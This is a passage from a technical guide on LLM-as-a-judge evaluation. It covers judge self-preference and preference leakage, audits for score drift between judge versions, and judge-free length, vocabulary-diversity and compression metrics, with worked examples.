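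The equal-quality labels are also approximate. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, the automatic labels matched human groupings of equally good answers 79.8% of the time.

### Explicit rubrics do not remove the bias

A rubric that asks for a yes or no on each criterion gives a judge less room to apply its own preferences. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether such rubrics remove self-preference in 12 judges. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

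On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, where code must pass a set of tests, most judges' ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, at 97%, and a ratio of two small error rates can easily become large. Its failures may also have been harder to spot. When answers were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, while GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group.

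Grouping by difficulty doesn't rule out repeated mistakes, because a model that misreads a coding problem may misread it again as judge. A comparison on the medical benchmark HealthBench is more convincing. It used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 as judge wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's.

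On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by nearly 11 points. But both Llama judges and two of the three Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so part of that excess is not self-preference.

Having the judge reason more doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they applied their control. In the IFEval test, turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

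### Preference leakage

A judge can favor another model that was trained on the judge's output or on output from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Preference Leakage*. They fine-tuned copies of the same small model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned copies against each other.

Their leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. If Gemini's excess for its own student is also 20%, the leakage score is 20%.

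With Mistral-7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between students can't produce these scores by itself.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that supplied the training data. When an older series from the same family judged the students, the score for GPT and Gemini fell to 2.8%. Leakage also depended on the training method, and the score was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the student was trained on those choices. Mixing in other training data reduced the effect in proportion, but there was no safe threshold. A team that fine-tunes its product on a model's answers should therefore avoid using that model or its close relatives as the judge.

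### Possible causes

One explanation for self-preference is that judges recognize their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether each answer was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. This is only a correlation, since the same features could make an answer both recognizable and appealing. Recognition also doesn't explain leakage well. Li and colleagues found that judges identified their students' text no better than chance, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Self-preference also fell slightly when *The Judge Is Not Impartial* revealed who wrote each answer.

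Another explanation is familiarity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict its words. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges' verdicts depended on perplexity whether or not the text was their own, and suggests that self-preference arises because a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Later evidence partly supports this. In the four-family experiment, controlling for predictability cut the estimated effect of belonging to the judge's family by 61%. But Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench among the most predictable quarter of answers.

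Style has the most direct support, because the bias fell when researchers changed it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, and Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In the leakage experiments, a rewrite that neutralized style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing format had nearly the same effect, but neither rewrite removed the bias completely.

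### Checking stylistic similarity

If style drives self-preference, the judge should overrate answers that resemble its own, whoever wrote them. A team can test this with a judge-free metric. The judge answers every evaluation prompt, preferably several times. A program then measures how similar each candidate's answer is to the judge's answers to the same prompt. Suitable measures include the frequencies of common words, the share of three-word sequences found in both texts, and differences in layout.

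The team also needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as human ratings or automatic checks. It can then fit

judge's score = a + b × similarity + c × quality + d × length

Here b estimates how much higher the judge scores an answer that resembles its own than a less similar answer of equal quality and length. If b is clearly above zero, similarity predicts the judge's error.

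A second judge from another family should score the same answers, using the same similarity values. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and b is 1.5 points for the first judge and 1.3 for the second. Most of the effect is then a preference both judges share, and only about 0.2 points are specific to the first. If the second judge's b were 0.1 instead, self-preference would be the more likely explanation.

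The estimate also helps interpret live scores. If a product's average similarity to the judge rises from 0.30 to 0.40 between versions, a b of 1.5 predicts a gain of 0.15 points even if quality hasn't improved. A gain of about that size is therefore little evidence that the product got better.

Awuni and colleagues ran a version of this check using embedding similarity, which did not predict the judges' preferences (p = 0.91). Controlling for it barely changed the family effect. Their encoder captures broad meaning and style but not particular habits such as lists or hedging, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of surface style. How predictable the text was to the judge did predict preferences. Computing this requires no verdict, but it does require the judge's word probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer.

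The check can't separate a preference for style from a preference for quality that the human ratings miss. When the judge is a strong model, answers that resemble its own may really be better, and noisy human ratings capture only part of that difference. In the four-family study, two annotators agreed with a kappa of just 0.48. Similar answers may also contain the same mistakes the judge would make, in which case b partly reflects the judge's failure to spot those mistakes. The check also can't show whether the judge favors a text because it recognizes the text as its own or because the text is familiar, since text that resembles the judge's own is likely to be both recognizable and easy to predict. Rewriting the same answers to be more or less like the judge's style, and having people confirm that the content hasn't changed, would give better evidence that style itself affects the score.

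## Testing for changes between judge versions

If a judge changes after a team tests it for bias, the test results may no longer hold, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. To check, the team can have both versions score the same texts. Any systematic difference in those scores must come from the judge.

### How a judge changes under the same name

The most obvious cause is new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Providers often sell a model under a general name, or alias, and can later point that alias at a newer model.

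The serving stack (the software and hardware that run the model) can also change. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the programs running a model translate it into instructions for particular chips, which can alter the numerical results even when the weights are identical. Providers may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. This can measurably affect the model's accuracy on close decisions.

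Changes like these are common on some services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, and none in 19 OpenAI models. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it works only where the provider reveals these probabilities. It also can't identify the cause of a change or show whether a judge's scores changed.

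A team can also change the judge by editing the scoring prompt. Li gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit. The average overall score for summaries fell by 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, and only 26% of the summaries kept their old score. Replacing the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash and keeping the original prompt changed no average by more than about 0.07.

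### Scoring identical texts with both versions

A clean comparison between judge versions requires the same texts, prompt, parser and decoding settings. Each version should also score the texts at least twice, so that the team can tell the effect of the version change from ordinary noise.

The team should save the old version's scores before the update, because the old version may become unavailable. The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 essay-scoring judges.

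Comparing how often each judge version agrees with people can miss changes between versions. Yang and colleagues tested four successive MiniMax releases on three sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Two judges with equal accuracy can still make mistakes on different texts, and accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether one judge would give higher scores than the other.

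### Shifted origin, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang propose a simple model of what can change. Version v of a judge gives text x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the text on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and the constant b_v makes the judge more lenient or more severe. The function g_v turns the result into a score, and a better result always gets a higher score. An update can change w_v, b_v or g_v, and each change causes a different kind of failure.

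| Failure | What changes | Signature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted origin | The constant b | The average moves, but texts keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
| Changed order | The relative weights w | Some pairs of texts trade places | Rescore the texts, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | The function g becomes nearly flat | Most texts get the same score, though the written reasons still differ | Do not use the new judge |

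Changing how much each criterion counts can reverse a ranking even if both judge versions score every criterion identically. Suppose the old version counts soundness and novelty equally, while the new version counts soundness three times as much as novelty. Text B scores 2 points higher than text A on novelty and 1 point lower on soundness. Under the old weights B leads by 2 − 1 = 1 point, but under the new weights it trails by 3 − 2 = 1 point.

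Lost resolution is easy to miss because a judge that gives every text the same score does perfectly on many bias tests, such as those that check whether padding an answer or adding headings changes its score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that stability under irrelevant edits does not guarantee sensitivity to relevant ones. The paper tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. With the judges set to be similarly stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones.

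### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested their model on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. They set aside 48 as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The judges were three pairs of neighboring open-weight versions, which the researchers ran themselves so that no provider could change them. They registered the main analyses before collecting the scores.

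In the table, a positive shift means the new version gives higher scores. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the distance between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors. Distances and shifts are in standard deviations (SD).

| Upgrade | Shift in average | τ, old against new | τ on a rerun, old / new | Tied pairs | Sound–flawed distance |
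|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 18% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 26% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 86% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The Qwen upgrade mainly shifted the zero point of the scoring scale. The new version was more lenient, but the two versions' rankings of proposals matched almost as closely as repeated rankings by the same version.

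The Gemma upgrade changed the order of the proposals but barely moved their average score, and that small shift could be chance. The new version, Gemma 4, was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. They seem to be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores correlated with reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team in this position would do better to rescore its old texts with the new judge than to go back to the old one.

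Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set, as noted earlier. Its replies otherwise looked normal. The parser found a score in every reply the researchers checked, the replies were of ordinary length, and the written reasons shared little wording, with an average three-word overlap of 0.047.

Low overlap shows only that the wording differed, and a model can vary its wording without saying anything meaningful. A better check was to ask for a list of defects with no score. The new version listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed anchors and 8.0 for sound ones, while the old version listed fewer for flawed anchors (11.7) than for sound ones (12.5). The new model could therefore still distinguish the proposals to some extent, and it seems to fail when converting its assessment into a score.

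The collapse also depended on the prompt and the subject. Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors given the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. On 48 pieces of Python code, the same version didn't collapse, and its most common score covered only 31% of them, but it was much more lenient than its predecessor, by 0.79 SD. A team therefore has to test a new version on its own prompt and kind of text.

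Zhang and Yang also report that the Mistral upgrade replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. This figure is less certain than the collapse. In a later analysis in the same paper, turnover is 34% to 52% across all three upgrades. With 86% of pairs tied, the tie-breaking rule determines much of the selection. The old version was also inconsistent, with a τ of only 0.34 between its two runs.

New versions of a judge might score differently because they know more about the proposals. To test this for Qwen and Gemma, the researchers gave both versions of each judge the same sheet of facts about a proposal. The difference between the versions' scores shrank by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance, and sheets of irrelevant facts shrank it by at least as much. Adding neutral background information to the prompt is therefore unlikely to make two versions agree.

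### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turned these findings into a test to run before a new judge scores anything important. It takes about 200 judge calls on anchors from the team's own domain, which must include texts known to be good and texts known to be flawed. The test asks three questions in this order:

1. Has the new version lost resolution? It fails if more than half its scores fall on one value, or if the distance between good and flawed anchors is below 0.30 SD. The team should then not deploy it.
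2. Has the order changed? The test compares the agreement between versions with each version's agreement with itself. If the first is lower than both of the others, the team should rescore its texts or keep the old judge.
3. Has the origin shifted? If more than 10% of anchors move across the pass mark, the team should recalibrate on the anchors.

The share of scores on one value is a more reliable sign of lost resolution than the distance. Mistral's distance of 0.24 was so close to the limit that it triggered the alarm in only about half of the simulated anchor sets, but 93% of its scores fell on one value, far above the limit of one half.

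The rule for changed order is too strict as written. Agreement between versions was lower than either version's agreement with itself in all three open-weight upgrades and when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, yet Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration for both Qwen and GPT. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Agreement between versions fell below the less consistent version's self-agreement by 0.04 for GPT and 0.07 for Qwen, but by 0.19 for Gemma. A team could rescore only when the shortfall is large.

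The GPT upgrade was one of two tests on judges that were not used to set the thresholds. GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of verdicts changed between pass and fail. The other test replaced DeepSeek's V4 Flash with V4 Pro, which was 0.42 SD more lenient. In both cases the audit detected no loss of resolution and indicated that recalibration was needed.

Anchors can misstate the size of a shift. When both GPT versions scored 220 further proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD, larger than on the anchors, and 33% of verdicts crossed the pass mark. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 SD compared with 0.11 SD on ordinary proposals. About 24 anchors were usually enough to diagnose a working judge correctly, but a result near a threshold needs a larger sample. The audit is for planned upgrades. Detecting unannounced ones requires continuously re-scoring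 human-labeled anchors, which a later section covers.

### Newer judges are not always stricter

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit tested five judge replacements on 977 Brazilian exam essays, each scored from 0 to 1000. Every judge scored every essay three times.

| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
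| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient with one version change and much stricter with the next. These judges ran on a hosted service, so the serving stack as well as the weights could have contributed to the differences.

Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the largest drop. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, because a shift that affects all essays equally does not change correlation. A form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily clearly changed in four of the five replacements, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would also stay the same.

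Scoring a few essays with both versions is a more direct check. The difference between versions varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. If the standard deviation is 60, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 60 / √20 ≈ 13 points, which is small enough for a 45-point shift to stand out but not a 19-point one. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the 19-point change took about 100.

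Changes between versions were much larger in peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models rate submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Across the whole conference, about 24% of the initial human ratings were a 3 or 4, so the older versions were far more lenient than the human reviewers and the newer ones were somewhat stricter.

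Telling the judges the acceptance rate didn't fix this. On a smaller sample, Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The two Opus versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. Guo also asked each version for a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73, although their accept shares differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the ranking also changed somewhat between versions.

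To find the source of the drop, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from both versions' critiques of 79 papers, then had each version rate every critique without seeing the paper. Averaged over the two raters, the accept rate was 35 points lower for critiques by Opus 5.5 than for those by Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 when rating the same critiques, which reduced the net effect to 21 points. The remaining 30 points of the 51-point drop arose because Opus 4.6 was more generous in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone, by a wider margin than Opus 5.5 was. In a test on 22 papers where the raters could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 was 14 points harsher than Opus 4.6.

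So Opus 5.5 mainly assessed the papers differently. Zhang and Yang's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that both versions make the same assessments z(x) and differ only in how they turn them into a score. Their data suggest that this assumption is often false. For proposals whose score had moved by at least a point, another language model compared the reasons the two versions had written. The versions had made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral.

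A judge-free metric applied to the judge's critiques can reveal this kind of change. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in a neutral style, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Counting weaknesses would not have revealed the Mistral collapse, which affected the scores but not the reasons.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses texts that both judge versions have scored to convert scores from one version's scale to the other's. Under a monotone recalibration, a text that originally scored higher than another never gets a lower converted score than that other text. The simplest monotone recalibration adds a constant to every score.

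Suppose an old judge scores four texts, and two possible replacements score them again.

| Text | Old judge | Replacement with shifted origin | Replacement with changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Adding 1 to the old scores reproduces the first replacement exactly. It also gives the right average for the second, but every individual score is wrong by a point, and D still ranks first although the new judge scores C highest. No monotone rule can put A above B or C above D. The closest one converts the scores of A and B to 5.5 and those of C and D to 7.5, which leaves each pair tied.

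Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, in their model, if the texts are varied enough, an increasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists only when the criteria keep the same relative weights. Lost resolution is a worse problem because no method can recover the old differences from the new scores. For example, if the new judge gives every text a 7, the conversion turns every old score into a 7.

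Recalibration gave similarly mixed results on real scores. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted on at least 40 ordinary proposals typically removed about three quarters or more of the shift in the average. But even a line fitted on all 220 proposals accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. For GPT, recalibration on the anchors cut the share of verdicts that differed at the pass mark from 33% to 19%, but could not change which proposals ranked highest. In the essay audit, recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average, but the typical error against human scores across all judges fell only from 191 points to about 154.

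The choice of anchor texts for fitting the conversion also matters. Gemma 3 scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so the conversion was extrapolating outside that range. It multiplied old scores by 2.5 and made the difference between versions much larger.

Guo set a separate cutoff for each version so that each accepted its own top 30% of papers. The Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings. But each version accepted 17 papers, and they had only about 12 in common.

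Recalibration is therefore most useful for averages and pass rates, such as those in a dashboard's trend line. A team that needs to know which individual answers improved should save the old outputs and have the new judge score them alongside the current ones. If there are too many to score, a random sample is enough to compare averages.

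## Choosing and computing length, word and layout metrics

The cross-check has to test the judge-free metrics as well as the judge, because both can mislead. A reply can look less varied only because it is longer, and a count of apologies can fall because the model now apologizes in different words.

### Choosing metrics before looking at the scores

A team should start with the changes it expects or fears and pick one or two metrics for each. A team that has just told its model to be friendlier might count praise. If it has switched to a cheaper model, it might worry more about refusals and very short replies.

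| Change to detect | Metric | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Words per reply; share of repeated three-word sequences | Padding in fresh words |
| Heavier formatting | Headings, list items and code blocks per reply | Whether the layout helps the reader |
| More hedging, apologies or praise | Share of replies containing a listed phrase | Paraphrases |
| More refusals | Share of replies with a refusal phrase | Answers that leave out the hard part without saying so |
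| More clarifying questions | Share of replies ending in a question mark | Requests such as "Tell me which phone you have" |
| Narrower vocabulary | Moving-average type-token ratio | The same idea in new words |
| Stock text across many replies | Distinct-n or compression ratio on pooled replies | Templates with varied wording |
| Rewritten answers | Overlap of word sequences between versions | Changes in meaning that alter few words, such as an added "not" |

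The team should finalize its list of metrics before anyone looks at the judge's scores. If it computes 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone who already knows that the win rate rose can easily find a metric that seems to explain the rise. The list should give each metric's exact formula and the smallest change that would matter. A later section covers the statistical tests.

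A fixed list will miss some unexpected words. Few people would have thought to put "goblin" on a list for ChatGPT, for example. A team can also search for any word or phrase whose frequency has changed, as long as it finds candidates in one sample of replies and tests them in another. Among thousands of phrases, some will seem to have surged by chance. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review covering models from eight developers.

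### Length and layout

Words are the easiest unit of length to interpret. Sentences are harder to count because periods also appear in "e.g." and "3.5". List items often have no periods, so a switch from prose to bullet points can look like a switch to very long sentences.

Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or word fragment. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a new model can produce a different token count for the same text. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider's token total may also include reasoning that the user never reads.

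To avoid depending on a tokenizer, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, count characters. Their benchmark has 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, each paired with the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. The score is the excess length:

excess = max(0, length of reply − length of shortest sufficient answer)

For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the sufficient answer "Canberra" has 8 characters. The reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37, so its excess is 29. The wrong answer "Sydney" has an excess of zero, because this metric doesn't measure correctness. It works only for questions with an agreed minimal answer, but a few dozen of these can show whether a model has started adding unnecessary words. Borisov and colleagues report the median excess for each category of prompt, so that a few very long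 replies don't skew the result.

For layout, a markdown parser is safer than a simple search for symbols. A line that starts with # is a heading in markdown but a comment in Python, and a simple search would count both. If a model replaces its headings with lines of bold text, even a parser's heading count drops to zero, though the page looks much the same.

Averages can also hide changes in layout. Suppose 10 of 100 replies contain 12 list items each, and a month later 60 of 100 contain 2 each. The average is 1.2 items per reply both times, but six times as many replies now contain a list. The team should report both the average and the share of replies with at least one list item.

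### Two replies measured by hand

Suppose a user asks, "Why won't my phone charge?" The old version of a product replies:

> Check the cable first. If the cable works, clean the port.

The new version replies:

> Great question! Check the cable first. If the cable works, clean the port. If the port is clean, try a new charger.

The counts below ignore capitalization and punctuation, and word pairs can cross sentence boundaries. N is the number of words and T is the number of distinct words.

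| Metric | Formula | Old reply | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with spaces | | 58 | 115 |
| Sentences | | 2 | 4 |
| Words | N | 11 | 22 |
| Distinct words | T | 8 | 15 |
| Type-token ratio | T / N | 8/11 = 0.73 | 15/22 = 0.68 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio, five-word window | average T / N over all windows | 32/35 = 0.91 | 83/90 = 0.92 |
| Distinct-2 | distinct word pairs / all word pairs | 9/10 = 0.90 | 18/21 = 0.86 |

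In the old reply, "the" occurs three times, "cable" twice and six other words once each, which makes eight distinct words. In the new reply, "the" occurs four times, "cable", "if", "clean" and "port" twice each, and ten other words once each, which makes 15 distinct words.

The moving average takes words 1 to 5, then words 2 to 6, and so on, and averages the type-token ratios of these windows. The old reply has seven windows. Four contain five distinct words and three contain four, so the average is 32/35. The new reply has 18 windows. Twelve contain five distinct words, five contain four and one contains three, so the average is 83/90.

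Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words, called n-grams. The old reply has ten word pairs, and only "the cable" repeats. The new reply has 21, and "the cable", "if the" and "the port" each occur twice.

Jaccard overlap, the measure that Zhang and Yang applied to judges' written reasons, is the number of distinct n-grams found in both texts divided by the number found in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

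All nine of the old reply's distinct pairs occur in the new reply, which has 18, so J = 9/18 = 0.50. The model rewrote nothing and only added an opening and a last sentence. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026), a study of comments by AI agents on a social platform, calculates a one-way measure, the share of a comment's n-grams that earlier comments did not contain. Here, 50% of the new reply's pairs are absent from the old one, but none of the old reply's pairs are absent from the new one. The team should compute this share in both directions to distinguish additions from rewriting.

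An overlap metric needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same version. If two runs of the old version overlap at 0.35 on average, an overlap of 0.33 between the old and new versions is little evidence of change.

### Why longer replies look less varied

The type-token ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.68 even though the vocabulary grew. The new reply uses every word of the old one and seven others, but words like "the" and "if" recur as a text gets longer, which lowers the ratio.

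*A Penalty Goes a Long Way* (Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) attributes this effect to the Herdan-Heaps law, an observed pattern in which the number of distinct words, T, grows more slowly than the total number of words, N. The law is usually written T = K × N^β, with β below 1. If β is 0.7, doubling the length multiplies the type-token ratio by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. For example, a 100-word reply with 70 distinct words has a ratio of 0.70. If the model continued to 200 words without changing how it chooses words, it would use about 114 distinct words, and the ratio would fall by 19% to 0.57.

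The same thing happens with real text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news articles, averaging 452 words, with the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76. One of its measures adds distinct-1 through distinct-4, computed on all the texts joined together, so it can't exceed 4. The full articles scored 2.64, 13% below the 3.04 for their opening sentences. The moving-average ratio differed by only 2% (0.837 and 0.856). Pooled measures depend on the total amount of text, so the number of replies in each batch matters as well as their length.

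Differences in reply length can distort diversity comparisons between model versions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that training on human preferences tends to make replies longer, so n-gram measures can understate a tuned model's diversity.

A longer text may still be more varied. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), texts by language models averaged 466 words and texts by people 273, but the models' texts scored higher on the moving average, at 43.0 compared with 38.5 on that paper's scale. Dividing average distinct words by average total words, a ratio that tends to fall as texts get longer, also gives a higher result for the models, at 0.54 compared with 0.48 for the people.

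### Remedies for the length effect

The moving average is the best default for single replies because every window has the same number of words. Scores from different window sizes aren't comparable, and the size varies between papers. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) uses 25 words, while Deshpande and colleagues use 32. A reply shorter than the window needs a separate rule. The moving average also misses repetition over longer distances, so the score barely changes if a model repeats its first paragraph at the end of a long reply.

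In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) computed the moving average for each reply separately and averaged the results, because a window that spans two replies mixes unrelated texts. They also measured vocabulary across pooled replies, and the results can differ. Asking ChatGPT to write as an erudite person with a rich vocabulary raised the pooled measures but had little effect on the per-reply ones. Perhaps each reply was about as varied as before but used different rare words from the others, which would show up only in the pooled measures.

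Another remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, as *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) does. The first 11 words of the new phone reply include nine distinct words, for a ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the old reply. The new version now looks more varied, mostly because it opens with "Great question!" Truncation makes the ratio depend heavily on how replies begin and removes any repetition at the end.

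Truncating texts before measuring repetition can change how models rank. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full summaries by StableLM were more repetitive than those by Llama-2, with compression ratios of 2.72 and 2.54. After truncation the order reversed, with 2.39 for StableLM and 2.96 for Llama-2, possibly because Llama-2 often began its summaries with the same phrase.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, adjust distinct-n for length. For single words, their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

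EAD = T / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^N])

The denominator is the number of distinct words expected in N random draws from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. Across ten dialogue systems, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems are too few to measure such gains precisely.

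EAD barely changes the score of a single short reply, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With V = 30,522, a vocabulary size used by Liu and colleagues, 22 random draws would produce 21.99 distinct words on average, so the new phone reply still scores 0.68. The adjustment matters only when the text is long compared with the vocabulary. Martínez and colleagues collected 126 ChatGPT essays containing 52,778 words, of which 4,551 were distinct. The plain ratio of distinct to total words is 0.086, while EAD, which divides by the expected number of distinct words (about 25,100), is 0.18.

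EAD therefore suits pooled replies, but even there it isn't fully reliable, because real words aren't equally likely. Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter posts. Implementations also differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) takes V from the model's tokenizer and averages EAD over sequences of one to five tokens, so changing the tokenizer can change the score.

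Deshpande and colleagues instead penalize replies that miss a target length L:

score = T / (N + |N − L|)

The target length determines which phone reply scores higher. With a target of 22 words, the old reply scores 8/22 = 0.36 and the new one 0.68. With a target of 11, the old reply scores 0.73 and the new one 15/33 = 0.45. In the experiments by Deshpande and colleagues, the score's correlation with length went from −0.42 to +0.91 as the target rose from 100 to 400 words. That dependence on the target suits their purpose of selecting varied texts of a required length, but a cross-check needs length and vocabulary as separate numbers.

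A team can also control length when it generates the text. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this during training, partly because there is no reliable way to normalize an LLM judge's scores for length. A product team could run an extra test that asks both versions for replies of about 150 words. That instruction may also change the style, so this test should supplement the ordinary one.

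For most teams, a sensible combination is the word count, the moving average for each reply, and distinct-2 on pooled samples with equal total word counts.

### Compression

A compression program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. The more a text repeats itself, the smaller the compressed file:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

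This ratio detects repeated phrases of any length, including stock sentences that recur across pooled replies, without requiring a choice of n. Some researchers divide the other way, so a higher number means less repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports ratios of this kind, 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, which become 1.85 and 1.70 under the formula above. Any report should state which way the ratio is divided.

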